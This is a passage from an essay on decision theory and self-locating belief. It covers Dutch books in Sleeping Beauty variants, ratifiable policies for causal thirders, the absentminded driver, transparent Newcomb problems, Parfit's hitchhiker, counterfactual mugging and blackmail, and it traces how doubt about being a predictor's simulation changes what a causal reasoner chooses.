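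Conitzer's Dutch book turns this weakness into a certain loss. Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday. One coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second coin decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. On Sunday, Beauty buys a $20 ticket that pays $42 if the second coin lands "grey". Each time she wakes in a white or black room, the bookmaker offers her a $24 ticket that pays $33 if the second coin landed "opposite".

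Because Beauty always wakes twice, both versions of halfing agree with thirding that her credence in "opposite" should be 2/3 when she is in a white room. An evidential reasoner who buys a ticket in a white room expects to buy one in a black room too, so she calculates a gain of $18 on "opposite" and a loss of $24 on "grey". Her expected gain is 2/3 × $18 − 1/3 × $24 = $4, so she buys. She then loses $2 overall, however the coins land.

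Her calculation goes wrong because it includes only some of the black rooms. Judged from Sunday, buying in black rooms gains money in two of the possible worlds and loses it in the one where Monday's room is black and Tuesday's is grey. Waking in a white room rules out that last world, so she counts the gains from buying in black rooms and leaves out the loss. A causal reasoner in a white room ignores black-room purchases. She values the ticket at 2/3 × $33 = $22, less than its price, so she refuses it.

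## Why the best policy is stable for a causal thirder, and why worse ones can be too

A causal thirder is guaranteed to find the ex ante optimal policy only when each of her choices adds a fixed amount to the total payoff. Many Newcomblike problems don't meet this condition, including the one in which the predictor follows the majority of three simulations. Piccione and Rubinstein proved a weaker result that also covers these problems. They showed that every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable for a causal thirder, meaning that if she expects to follow it, she sees no gain in departing from it.

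The theorem applies when a policy affects the outcome only through the acts of the agent's exact copies, and all the copies want the same outcome. A predictor that simulates you meets these conditions if the simulation wants the real chooser to have the money, but one that reads your genes does not.

### The proof

Suppose you follow some policy and are in a situation that could arise at several locations, such as the real room and the simulated one. Let *f*(*s*) be the expected number of times you are at location *s* under this policy, and let *N* be the sum of *f*(*s*) over all locations. For an act *A*, such as taking one box, let *g*(*s*) be the average gain from choosing *A* just once, at location *s*, and otherwise following the policy.

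1. Change the policy slightly, so that whenever you are in this situation you choose *A* with a small probability *ε* and otherwise do as before.
2. Each visit to *s* now has probability *ε* of a switch to *A*, which gains *g*(*s*) on average if it is the only switch. Double switches hardly matter, since at *ε* = 0.001 the chance of switching at both of two locations is at most one in a million. The policy's ex ante value therefore changes by about *ε* times the sum of *f*(*s*) × *g*(*s*) over all the locations.
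3. By thirding, your credence in being at *s* is *f*(*s*)/*N*. The gain that a causal thirder expects from choosing *A* now, *G*, is therefore the same sum divided by *N*. So the policy's ex ante value changes by about *ε* × *N* × *G*.
4. If *G* were positive, a small enough *ε* would improve the policy. Nothing can improve the best policy, so under that policy *G* is never positive, whichever act *A* is.

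The proof works because a thirder weights each location by how often her policy takes her there, and the effect of a small change at that location, judged in advance, has the same weight. If she might face several situations that she can tell apart, the same steps apply to each separately.

### The driver at an exit

The absentminded driver gets 0 for leaving at the first exit, 4 for leaving at the second and 1 for driving past both. His best policy is to continue with probability 2/3 at each exit, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3. Under this policy he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second with probability 2/3, so thirding gives him credence 3/5 that he is at the first exit and 2/5 that he is at the second.

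Leaving now is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. Continuing at the first exit is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2, because he will then leave at the second with probability 1/3. Continuing at the second exit is worth 1. Overall, continuing is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5, the same as leaving, so he has no reason to depart from the policy.

With any other policy, he would want to change:

| Chance of continuing | Ex ante value | Leaving now, by thirding | Continuing now, by thirding |
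|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1/2 | 5/4 | 4/3 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 4/3 | 8/5 | 8/5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A causal halfer cannot stick to the best policy. Under that policy, his credence that he is at the first exit is 2/3, which is the 1/3 chance that he leaves there plus half of the 2/3 chance that he drives on. Leaving is then worth 4/3 and continuing 5/3, so he wants to continue more often. He is satisfied only when his chance of continuing is about 74 per cent, and that policy is worth about 1.316 in advance. The loss is small here but can be large, as in the case of the coin-flipping predictor.

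The 8/5 in the table is more than the 4/3 that the driver expected before he set out. *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (Piccione and Rubinstein 1997), a reply to commentators, discusses Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern's observation that at an exit the driver would refuse 4/3 to end the trip, although he would have thought it a fair offer beforehand. His refusal makes sense because, if he accepted such offers only occasionally, he would sometimes accept at the second exit, where carrying on with his policy is worth 2.

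### What the driver can change

The theorem assumes that the driver can change only what he does now. Suppose instead that he thinks he can choose a new policy for this exit and any later one. With a credence of 3/5 in being at the first exit, he calculates that continuing with probability 1/3 from now on has an expected value of 9/5, so he abandons the best policy. The only policy he would keep under this assumption is to leave with probability 5/9, which has an expected value of about 1.19 when evaluated before the drive.

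Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied that a driver at one exit cannot determine what he does at the other. Piccione and Rubinstein asked why the driver should think that a change of mind now is "no evidence about future behavior", when he will face identical circumstances later. That is a good question for an evidential reasoner, but a causal reasoner can accept that changing his mind now is evidence about the later choice and still deny that it influences that choice.

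Piccione and Rubinstein also describe a case in which the driver does have that influence. A computer program chooses his act at each exit, and he can let it run or permanently replace it with one that continues with some other fixed probability. They suggest that a rational driver should always keep a program that already computes the rational policy. But if the program follows the best policy and the replacement continues with probability 1/3, his expected payoff is 9/5 if he replaces it and 8/5 if he keeps it.

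This is consistent with the theorem, because the offer gives him new policies to choose from. If he accepts the replacement a quarter of the time, his ex ante value rises from 4/3 to 1.375. Accepting at the first exit lowers his payoff by 1/3 on average, but accepting at the second raises it by 1. Always keeping the program is no longer the best policy, so the theorem does not imply that he should be content with it.

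### Stable policies that are not the best

The converse of the theorem is false. Suppose the payoffs are now 1 for leaving at the first exit, 0 for leaving at the second, and 2 for driving past both. The driver should always continue. But if he expects always to leave, he concludes that he is at the first exit. Leaving is worth 1, while continuing would take him to the second exit, where he expects to leave and get 0. So he leaves, and the policy of always leaving is ratifiable.

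Even the worst policy is ratifiable in this case. If the driver continues with probability 1/4, his ex ante value is 7/8, the lowest of any policy. As a thirder, he has credence 4/5 that he is at the first exit, and leaving and continuing are each worth 4/5. He therefore expects no gain from changing a single choice, although either raising or lowering the probability at both exits would increase his ex ante value.

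The driver fails to coordinate with himself. Each time he chooses, he takes his choice at the other exit as given, so he cannot count the benefit of changing both. Thirding still gives him the right belief about where he is, since a driver who always leaves is always at the first exit. The policy he ends up with depends on how he expects himself to behave. If he thinks that he continues more than a quarter of the time, he prefers to continue.

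The same failure can undermine the simulation argument. In the earlier example, the transparent box holds $1,000, and a predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if most of its three simulations take one box. If you expect the other choosers to take both boxes, your choice cannot produce a majority even if you are a simulation. One-boxing then has no benefit, and it loses you $1,000 if you are real. Always taking both boxes is therefore ratifiable, although it is worth $1,000 and the best policy is worth slightly over $1,000,000.

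With these prizes, taking one box is better for you even if you think that each of the other choosers takes one box with a probability of only just over 1 in 6,000. With $500,000 in the transparent box, that probability has to be above about nine per cent. But a causal reasoner who is certain that its copies will take both boxes has no reason to take one box, however sure it is of being a simulation.

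A defender could add a rule that causal reasoners should follow their best ratifiable policy. By the theorem, this policy is always ex ante optimal, and each act under it has a causal justification. But following the rule means comparing whole policies, which causal decision theory does not require of an agent once it is choosing.

### Why randomising matters

The proof relies on shifting a policy slightly towards an act, which is impossible if the agent cannot randomise. With the original payoffs of 0, 4 and 1, the driver then has no ratifiable policy. If he expects always to continue, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either exit, so he expects 2 from leaving and only 1 from continuing. If he expects always to leave, he expects 4 from continuing and 0 from leaving. Piccione and Rubinstein first presented the paradox in this form, in which the best fixed plan is always to continue,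 but the driver wants to abandon it as soon as he reaches an exit.

The driver's random choices at the exits also have to be independent of each other. If he tosses a coin before setting out and follows the result throughout, he averages 1/2, because he either always leaves or always continues. If he tosses a coin at each exit, he averages 5/4. So exact copies that take their random numbers from the same program with the same starting state will all choose alike and lose this benefit.

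Bad policies can be ratifiable even when the agent can randomise. In Conitzer's game with three awakenings, the best policy is to press Right about 15 per cent of the time, which averages $221. This policy is ratifiable, but so is always pressing Right, which yields $100.

### Finding a stable policy

Tewolde and colleagues identified exactly which policies are ratifiable for a causal thirder. A policy's ex ante value is a polynomial in the probabilities it assigns to acts. For the original driver, it is 4*q* − 3*q*², where *q* is the chance of continuing. The slope of this polynomial, 4 − 6*q*, equals a causal thirder's expected gain from continuing instead of leaving, multiplied by the expected number of exits reached, 1 + *q*.

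In general, the ratifiable policies are the *Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points* of the ex ante value, where no permitted change to the probabilities has a positive first-order effect. The best policy is always one of these points, but so are other local maxima and sometimes a local minimum. In one of their examples, the player can earn 5 only by choosing L and then R at two points that she cannot tell apart. Always choosing a third option, C, is worth nothing but is ratifiable, because replacing C at only one of the points doesn't help. Choosing L and R with probability 1/2 each is worth 5/4.

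Finding the best policy can be very hard. Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo proved in 1992 that deciding whether any policy reaches a given value is NP-hard, so a fast general method for doing it would also give a fast way to solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Tewolde and colleagues proved that deciding whether any *ratifiable* policy reaches a given value is also NP-hard. A rule to follow the best ratifiable policy would therefore be no easier to apply than a rule to follow the best policy.

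Finding just one approximately ratifiable policy is easier. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Imperfect-Recall Games* that a fast method exists if moderate precision is enough. At very high precision, the problem is as hard as any in a class called CLS, which includes many searches for a local optimum of a smooth function.

In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026), Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues tested several methods on 61 problems, including some in which an agent cannot tell whether it is in a simulated test or the real world. A commercial program that searches for the best policy finished only on tiny problems. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a policy in the direction that improves it fastest, handled much larger ones. *Regret matching*, which favours acts that would have done better so far, was often many times faster than gradient descent and found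 policies that were at least as good.

Ratifiable policies also exist in some games with several players where the players' policies cannot all be optimal. In the 2024 paper, a forgetful footballer chooses a side before the whistle and again as she kicks, and can score only if the two choices match. The goalkeeper guesses a side. If the footballer always picks the same side, the goalkeeper can learn to block it, but if she randomises at both points, her two choices often differ. No pair of policies is optimal for both players. But Lambert, Marple and Shoham proved in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (2018) that every finite game has an equilibrium if each player treats her other choices as fixed.

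### Evidential reasoning with halfing

An evidential halfer avoids the driver's coordination failure. Suppose a course of events contains *k* copies of her, all with the same evidence. She divides her credence in that course of events equally among the copies, but counts the whole payoff for each one, since she assumes that they all choose alike. Her credences across the copies add up to the original probability, so she values each policy at its ex ante value. With payoffs of 1, 0 and 2, she compares 1 for always leaving with 2 for always continuing, and continues.

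When an agent might face several situations that it can tell apart, every ex ante optimal policy is stable for an evidential halfer, and every policy that is stable for an evidential halfer is also stable for a causal thirder. Tewolde and colleagues credit this hierarchy to Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022). It assumes that an evidential halfer's choice in one situation is no evidence about her choices in the others, so she can fail to coordinate too. Suppose one copy is in a red room and another is in a blue room, and they earn 2 if both press Left, 1 if both press Right, and nothing otherwise. If she expects to press Right in the blue room, she also presses Right in the red room.

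She could avoid this by treating her choice in one room as evidence about the other. But then the best policy may not be stable for her, as Conitzer's Dutch book with white, black and grey rooms shows. Always buying the $24 ticket loses $3 on average, so the best policy is to refuse it. Yet an evidential reasoner in a white or black room expects to gain $4 by buying it.

Conitzer explains this as two errors that usually cancel out. From a causal thirder's point of view, an evidential reasoner counts an act once for every similar copy, while a halfer gives too little credence to worlds with many indistinguishable copies. The errors cancel if the similar copies are exactly the indistinguishable ones. A copy in a black room is similar to one in a white room but distinguishable from it, so only the evidential reasoner's error remains.

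An evidential reasoner could insist that her choice in a white room is no evidence about her choice in a black room. Conitzer replies that this is implausible, and that we can suppose a brain scan has shown that the room's colour doesn't affect her decisions. The Dutch book still works if she is only 99 per cent sure of making the same choice in both rooms.

The argument doesn't depend on memory loss either. In another version, two psychological twins share a bank account, and one or both of them wake in separate rooms. Each twin buys the ticket because she expects the other, if awake, to buy one too, and together they are certain to lose money. Conitzer is more cautious about calling a *pair* irrational, but points out that these twins want exactly the same thing, unlike the players in a prisoner's dilemma. He also concedes that the argument doesn't seem to apply when an act is evidence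 about something else in the world, such as a predictor's decision.

### Dutch books against causal thirders

If a causal thirder can get stuck with a bad policy, a bookmaker might be able to exploit her. Korzukhin (2020), in *A Dutch book for CDT thirders*, argues that a bookmaker can do so in a generalised version of the Sleeping Beauty problem. Combined with Hitchcock's Dutch book against causal halfers, this would mean that causal reasoners can be exploited whether they are halfers or thirders. Korzukhin argues that the problem arises because causal decision theory lets outcomes the agent knows to be impossible influence her decision.

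Subtracting $200 from every payoff in Conitzer's game with three awakenings gives an example of the problem. Beauty now gets nothing if she never presses Right, wins $100 if she presses it once, loses $200 if she presses it twice, and loses $100 if she presses it three times. Suppose she cannot randomise and knows that she will make the same choice at every awakening. As before, a causal reasoner presses Right every time, so she loses $100, although she would have lost nothing by pressing Left every time. She presses Right because of the payoffs for pressing it exactly once or twice, even though she knows that neither will happen.

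When the theorem applies, a causal thirder who can randomise can stick to her best policy, which is worth at least zero because she can always refuse every bet. In this game, pressing Right about 15 per cent of the time wins her $21 on average. A bookmaker can therefore be sure of beating her only if she has settled on a worse policy. She may well have done so, because always pressing Right is still ratifiable.

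*Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* defends causal reasoners who lose money like this. A Dutch book is supposed to reveal an inconsistency in how someone values things, but her loss doesn't reveal one if acting differently would have left her worse off, given what the other player did. This defence is more convincing for two people with separate interests than for Beauty, who bears the combined gains and losses from all her awakenings.

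Zhang suggests that a causal reasoner who foresees such a loss can refuse to take part in the experiment. That would save her money if she had the choice, but it wouldn't help a simulation already facing the boxes. Zhang also objects that it is odd for a causal reasoner to treat Beauty's Tuesday choice as fixed on Monday, when it still lies in the future. But causal decision theory holds fixed whatever the present act does not influence, past or future, and the drug prevents Monday's choice from influencing Tuesday's.

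*Sleeping Kelly is a Thirder* (2025) argues that Beauty should maximise the growth rate of her wealth, a betting rule known as the Kelly criterion, and that this makes her a thirder who is safe from Dutch books. If she stakes a fraction of her wealth at each awakening, each bet multiplies her wealth by some factor, so the logarithms of those factors add up. Her choices then contribute separately to the total, as in Conitzer's additive problems, where causal thirders already did well. The argument therefore doesn't protect her in games like the one with three awakenings, where the value of each choice depends on the others.

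## Cases where the agent seems to know the outcome already

In Newcomb's problem, the chooser can't see into the opaque box, but in some related problems the agent chooses after apparently learning the outcome, so its choice seems to have nothing left to affect. Causal and evidential reasoners usually agree about these problems, because an act gives no evidence about something the agent already knows. Both do badly, since a predictor foresees what they will do with the knowledge. But an accurate simulation of the agent would have to see what the real agent sees, so seeing an outcome doesn't prove that it is real.

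### Two transparent boxes

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if it predicted that you would take only that box on seeing the money there. When you see the million, taking both boxes seems certain to get you $1,000 more, so causal and evidential reasoners take both. A predictor that foresees this leaves the second box empty, and they get only $1,000. The best policy to choose before seeing the boxes is to take only the second box if it is full.

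Suppose the predictor simulates you in front of a full box, and fills the real box if and only if the simulation takes one box. You could then be the simulation, the real chooser in front of a full box, or the real chooser in front of an empty one. Seeing a million in the box rules out only the third possibility, so you could still be the simulation.

If you expect to take one box, the simulation and the real chooser both see a full box, and your credence in being each should be 1/2 by thirding or halfing. If you are the simulation, one-boxing gets the real chooser $1,000,000, while two-boxing leaves them with the $1,000 beside an empty box. If you are real, one-boxing costs $1,000. The expected gain from one-boxing is therefore ½ × $999,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,000. (As before, the simulation has to want the real chooser to have the money.)

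If you expect to take both boxes and you see a full box, you must be the simulation, because no real chooser will ever see one. But then one-boxing would fill the real box and gain the real chooser $1,000,000, so expecting to two-box gives you a reason not to. If you take one box with probability *q*, a causal thirder's expected gain from one-boxing is $(1,000,000 − 2,000*q*)/(1 + *q*). This is positive for every *q*, so one-boxing is the only ratifiable response to a full box.

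In such cases, an agent's policy determines which instances of the agent exist as well as how they act, as Vladimir Nesov explained in a comment on *Can you control the past*. In one of his examples, a grandfather has children only if his grandchildren would take one box. If he decides by simulating them, a grandchild who is sure of taking both boxes should conclude that they are the simulation, even if they clearly remember a childhood.

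You can't work out that you are real from the stipulation that *you* see a full box, since a simulation of you would read the same description of the problem. This is a reply to the possible objection that the stipulation is about you, not about you or a simulation of you.

A more troubling reply is that if the boxes might be fake, the stated rules might be too. Perhaps the predictor fills the real box only if the simulation takes *both* boxes. If you thought this reversed rule was as likely as the stated one, the possible gains and losses to the real chooser would roughly cancel, and you should take both boxes for the certain $1,000. But with these prizes, you should take one box if your credence in being a simulation under the stated rule exceeds your credence in being one under the reversed rule by even a tenth of a percentage point.

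### What the predictor shows its simulation

Dawn Drescher (2022), in *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb’s Problem*, compares predictors that run different simulations. Some show one simulation a full box and another an empty one, and fall back on a default if the results conflict. The best policy varies with what the predictor does:

| What the simulations see | The predictor fills the real box if | Best policy | What it earns |
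|---|---|---|---|
| A full box | The simulation takes one box | One box if full, both if empty | $1,000,000 |
| An empty box | The simulation takes one box | Both boxes if full, one if empty | $1,001,000 |
| One sees each | Both simulations take one box | Always one box | $1,000,000 |
| One sees each | Either simulation takes one box | Both boxes if full, one if empty | $1,001,000 |

If the predictor simulates a causal reasoner only in front of an empty box, a reasoner who sees an empty box leaves the $1,000. It might be the simulation, and leaving the money would then cause the predictor to fill the real box. When the real reasoner sees a million dollars, it knows it isn't the simulation, which only sees an empty box, so it takes both boxes. This predictor is easy to beat because it never checks what the reasoner would do with a full box.

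Readers of *“Fake Options” in Newcomb’s Problem* disagreed about what to do on seeing an empty box. One said you should still take only the empty box, and that if you can do this, "you never actually have to". Another replied that you should change your behaviour in response to new evidence. For a causal reasoner, the answer depends on whether the predictor simulates anyone in front of an empty box. If it doesn't, anyone who sees an empty box is real and should take the $1,000.

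Drescher gives a credence of 2/3 in being a simulation when there are two simulations. That figure is correct before you look at the boxes. But if you and both simulations always take one box, seeing a full box rules out being the simulation with the empty one, and the credence falls to 1/2.

When both simulations have to take one box, a causal reasoner can also get stuck taking both. Suppose you expect to take both boxes whatever you see. When you see a full box, you must be a simulation, but one-boxing would achieve nothing because the other simulation will take both. When you see an empty box, one-boxing would achieve nothing if you are a simulation and would cost you $1,000 if you are real. Always taking both boxes is therefore ratifiable, although it earns only $1,000.

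Cooper and colleagues extend their results to agents who may see different things. They evaluate the choice at each observation while holding the policy at the other observations fixed. Every ex ante optimal policy still passes this test if the predictions vary smoothly with the policy, but a failure to coordinate like this one can also pass.

Drescher also considers avoiding the problem by precommitment. Before looking at the boxes, you put $1,001 in escrow and get it back only if you take one box. Taking both would then gain you $1,000 but forfeit the $1,001. If the predictor has not yet made its forecast, a causal reasoner has an ordinary reason to set up the escrow. The simulation argument applies to someone who can already see the million and has made no such arrangement.

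### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a similar problem in which you are stranded in the desert without cash. A selfish driver, who is an excellent predictor, will take you to the city only if he predicts that you will then withdraw $10,000 and give it to him. Once you are there, he can't make you pay. Causal and evidential reasoners keep their money when they reach the city, so the driver leaves them in the desert.

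Suppose the driver decides whether to take you to the city by simulating you at a cash machine there, with apparent memories of the ride. Being in the city is then like seeing a full box. The simulation always finds itself in the city, but the real you gets there only if the simulation pays.

The payoffs also match. If rescue is worth *R* to you and the driver's price is *C*, you get *R* − *C* if he rescues you and you pay, *R* if he rescues you and you don't, and 0 if he leaves you. If the second transparent box can hold *M* and the other holds *T*, the corresponding payoffs are *M*, *M* + *T* and *T*. Subtracting *T* from each gives *M* − *T*, *M* and 0, so the two problems differ only in their amounts.

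If you expect to pay, you are equally likely to be the simulation or the real traveller. Paying gains *R* − *C* if you are the simulation and costs *C* if you are the real traveller, so the expected gain is (*R* − 2*C*)/2. If rescue is worth $1,000,000 to you and paying costs $10,000, the expected gain is $490,000. If you expect not to pay, you must be the simulation, so you should pay.

When rescue is worth less than twice the price, a causal reasoner won't always pay. At *R* = $15,000, it pays with probability 3/4. This is also the best policy to choose in advance, with an expected value of $5,625 compared with $5,000 for always paying. The simulation and the traveller randomise separately, so sometimes the simulation pays and the traveller is rescued without paying. A driver could prevent this by calculating the traveller's probability of paying instead of running one simulation.

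### Counterfactual mugging

In Nesov's *counterfactual mugging*, the outcome you seem to know is a coin toss. A predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin, tells you that it landed tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails.

LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* reports that agents following causal or evidential decision theory refuse to pay, while agents following updateless decision theory pay because they follow the policy that looked best before they learned anything. Before the coin toss, the expected value of a policy of paying is ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950.

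To make its prediction on heads, Omega could simulate you hearing that the coin landed tails. Exactly one instance of you then hears this whichever way the coin lands: the simulation on heads, or the real you on tails. Omega's announcement is therefore no evidence about the coin. Thirders and halfers both assign credence 1/2 to being the simulation, whose payment would earn the real you $10,000. A causal reasoner calculates an expected gain of $4,950 from paying, and so pays. This equals the expected value of a policy of paying, calculated before the flip, because exactly one instance of you chooses on either outcome. An evidential reasoner also pays.

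*Simulation-aware causal decision theory* reaches this verdict for a prize of $1,000,000, and assumes that the predictor simulates you only on heads. If Omega runs the simulation before tossing the coin, there are two instances of you on tails and one on heads. A causal thirder still pays whenever the prize is above $100, which is the best policy. But a causal halfer now assigns a probability of only 1/4 to being the real you on tails, and so pays for any prize above $50.

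Some people worry that Omega could cheat you by running extra simulations. Suppose it asks for $101 on tails, offers only $100 on heads, and runs two simulations on heads. A causal thirder refuses to pay if Omega follows one simulation chosen at random. Your credence in being a simulation is 2/3, but each simulation controls only half of the prize on average, so the expected gain from paying is 2/3 × $50 − 1/3 × $101, or about −33 cents. Paying may seem worthwhile if you credit each simulation with the full prize, which gives 2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $101.

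The worry is justified if Omega gives the prize only when *both* simulations pay. A causal thirder who expects its other instances to pay thinks that if it is a simulation, it controls the whole $100. So it keeps paying and loses an average of 50 cents a game. Refusing is also ratifiable here and is the better policy.

### A mugging staked on a digit of pi

In the *logical* version of the mugging, Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. It tells you that the 10,000th digit is even and asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided it predicted that you would pay when told the digit was even. If Omega is telling the truth, the simulation that would earn you the $10,000 exists only in an impossible world.

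This needn't stop a causal reasoner who can't calculate the digit. Either the digit is even and you are real, or it is odd and you are a simulation that Omega is lying to. One of these is impossible, but you don't know which. If you would bet on the digit at even odds, you can give each possibility a credence of 1/2 and pay as before.

A comment on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the mugging is well defined if you don't check the digit, "because Omega can just lie to you". If you do check and the digit is odd, your simulation will also find that it is odd, so there may be no answer to what you would have done after verifying that it was even.

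Someone who can calculate the digit can therefore test whether they are the simulation. If their result contradicts what Omega said, they are the simulation and should pay; otherwise they are real and should refuse. This policy earns $5,000 on average, $50 more than always paying. To prevent it, Omega would have to corrupt the simulation's arithmetic so that it seems to confirm the lie. They should then pay even after checking if their credence in being such a simulation is above 1/101.

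A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* asked whether people would still pay if Omega replaced the digit of pi with "0". Omega would then simulate the reasoner only if zero were odd. A causal reasoner that is sure zero is even can be sure it isn't the simulation, so it refuses to pay.

These answers create a tension between agents with different abilities. According to *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, a "stupid" agent that can't calculate the digit should pay, and a "smart" one that finds it as obvious as 1 = 1 should refuse. But a stupid agent asked to write a smart one will want to write one that pays. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* explains why with the example of an AI that can't calculate the digit and has to decide whether its more powerful successor will pay. To this AI, having the successor pay is a bet that wins $10,000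 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.

The successor's choice is that simple only if it can't tell whether Omega is lying. If Omega leaves the simulation's arithmetic intact, the AI does better by writing a successor that checks the digit and pays only if Omega is lying. A causal successor would do this anyway. If Omega corrupts the simulation's arithmetic, the AI wants a successor that always pays, but a causal successor that trusts its calculations will refuse, so doubt about being a simulation no longer leads it to the best policy.

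### Blackmail

Simulations can also change an evidential reasoner's mind when a causal reasoner already has the right answer. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a stock-trading AI that thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and perfectly predicts whether the trader would pay if it received a message that asks for $100 million and explains the whole arrangement. She sends the message if there is no scandal and the trader would pay, or if there is a scandal and it would refuse.

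An evidential reasoner who receives the message pays, because paying would mean that there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, while refusing would mean that there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. A causal reasoner refuses because paying can't prevent a scandal. Refusing is also by far the better policy, since the researcher has no reason to write to a trader that would refuse unless there is a scandal.

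Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, argues that if someone simulates us to predict our actions, our doubt about being the simulation makes our reasoning "more updateless". Suppose the researcher makes her prediction by showing the message to a simulation of the trader. The simulation reads it whether or not there is a scandal:

| Policy | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss |
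|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Simulation and trader read it; trader loses $100 million | Only the simulation reads it; trader loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Refuse | Only the simulation reads it; trader loses nothing | Simulation and trader read it; trader loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

An agent that refuses can no longer infer from the message that there is a scandal, because the agent is probably the simulation. An evidential halfer keeps the prior probabilities, so it calculates the losses in the last column and refuses. An evidential thirder calculates losses of about $100.1 million and $1.2 million, and also refuses.

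Under either rule, the trader refuses if it thought beforehand that there was more than about a 0.2 per cent chance that the researcher uses a simulation. The threshold is this low because, without a simulation, a trader that refuses would see the message only if there was a scandal. Scandals are so rare that even an unlikely simulation is a serious alternative explanation for the message.

Soares and Fallenstein also describe a blackmailer who exploits causal reasoners. She can release a computer virus that will cost the trader at least $150 million unless it pays her $100 million within a day. She releases the virus only if she is quite sure the trader will pay. Once the virus is out, a causal reasoner pays to avoid the larger loss.

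If the blackmailer checks whether the trader will pay by simulating it in a situation where the virus seems to have been released, a trader that reasons causally will refuse. If it expects to pay, it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real trader. Refusing saves the real trader $100 million if it is the simulation, because the blackmailer will then not release the virus, and costs $50 million more than paying if it is real. If it expects to refuse, it must be the simulation, because the real virus would not have been released, so it has even more reason to refuse.

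But the blackmailer can avoid this by asking for less, say $60 million. If a trader that expects to pay refused instead, it would save $60 million if it is the simulation but lose an extra $90 million if it is real. Paying and refusing are then both ratifiable. In general, a trader that expects to pay will keep paying if the demand is less than half the threatened loss.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz criticises Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, under which agents should refuse to pay blackmailers, for "insane recommendations" about blackmail, the twin Prisoner's Dilemma and transparent boxes. In his example, you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once, and he thinks you should obviously pay. A causal reasoner that expects to pay will agree, even if it thinks it is as likely to be the blackmailer's simulation as the real target.

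### Knowing that one is real

The simulation argument fails in all these problems if the predictor makes its forecast without creating a copy or simulation that you might be. Parfit's driver might just read your face. If you know the driver does this, you know when you reach the city that you are the real traveller, and a causal reasoner would then keep the $10,000. The driver foresees this and leaves the causal reasoner in the desert.

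*Notes on can you control the past* imagines a predictor called Omicron that can predict how many boxes you would take but not what you would draw. Its model lacks most of your experience, so if you remember feeling the wind on your face and trust the memory, you can conclude that you aren't in the model. You would then take both transparent boxes if Omicron had filled the second one.

Neal considers a predictor that doesn't model individual participants and makes the same prediction for all of them. If the boxes were transparent, a participant who saw the million would know that everyone's box was full, so leaving the $1,000 behind would benefit nobody.

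With transparent boxes, an evidential reasoner's choice also depends on the predictor's method, because the reasoner loses its usual reason for taking one box once it can see the money and knows that it is not a simulation.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that matching behaviour might be enough to make something a possible location for the agent. If it is, a causal reasoner in front of a full box could count Omicron's calculation as a possible location and leave the $1,000. But the reasoner would have to doubt something it seems to know from experience.

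If the predictor does run a simulation, evidence that you are real has to be stronger in some of these problems than in others before it changes a causal reasoner's choice. The table assumes that you expect your other instance to make the same choice:

| Problem and choice | Gain if you are the simulation | Cost if you are real | Credence in being the simulation must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent boxes: take one | $999,000 | $1,000 | 0.1% |
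| Hitchhiker: pay, if rescue is worth $1,000,000 | $990,000 | $10,000 | 1% |
| Counterfactual mugging: pay | $10,000 | $100 | About 1% |
| Virus: refuse to pay $100 million | $100 million | $50 million | 33% |

A causal reasoner who is 99.5 per cent sure of being real should therefore leave the $1,000 in its transparent box, but refuse the driver and Omega. With the virus, being 70 per cent sure of being real is enough to make the reasoner give in. A blackmailer thus has a reason to convince her victims that she doesn't use simulations, whereas the driver does better if his passengers suspect that he does.

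## When correlation is partial or noisy

The simulation argument has so far assumed a specific account of the copies, in which the predictor runs one simulation, runs three, or tosses a coin to decide whether to run one. Many correlations come with no such account. A twin may reason much as you do but be more indecisive, and a predictor may be right 75 per cent of the time for unknown reasons. Cooper and colleagues ask whether a causal reasoner can treat these correlations as if they came from simulations, so that the ex ante optimal policy is still ratifiable. They prove that this is possible when the correlation is smooth, but that in some cases where it jumps suddenly, no reasonable theory of self-locating belief makes the policy ratifiable.

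### Dependence functions

A *dependant* is a part of the world, such as a prediction or a twin, whose behaviour varies with your policy. A *dependence function*, *F*, maps each policy you might have to the dependant's policy. If there are only two acts and you cooperate with probability *p*, the dependant cooperates with probability *F*(*p*). For an exact copy, *F*(*p*) = *p*. If the dependant behaves the same way whatever your policy is, *F* is constant. *F* describes what you should expect of the dependant given your policy, whether the link is explained by simulation, a shared upbringing or something else.

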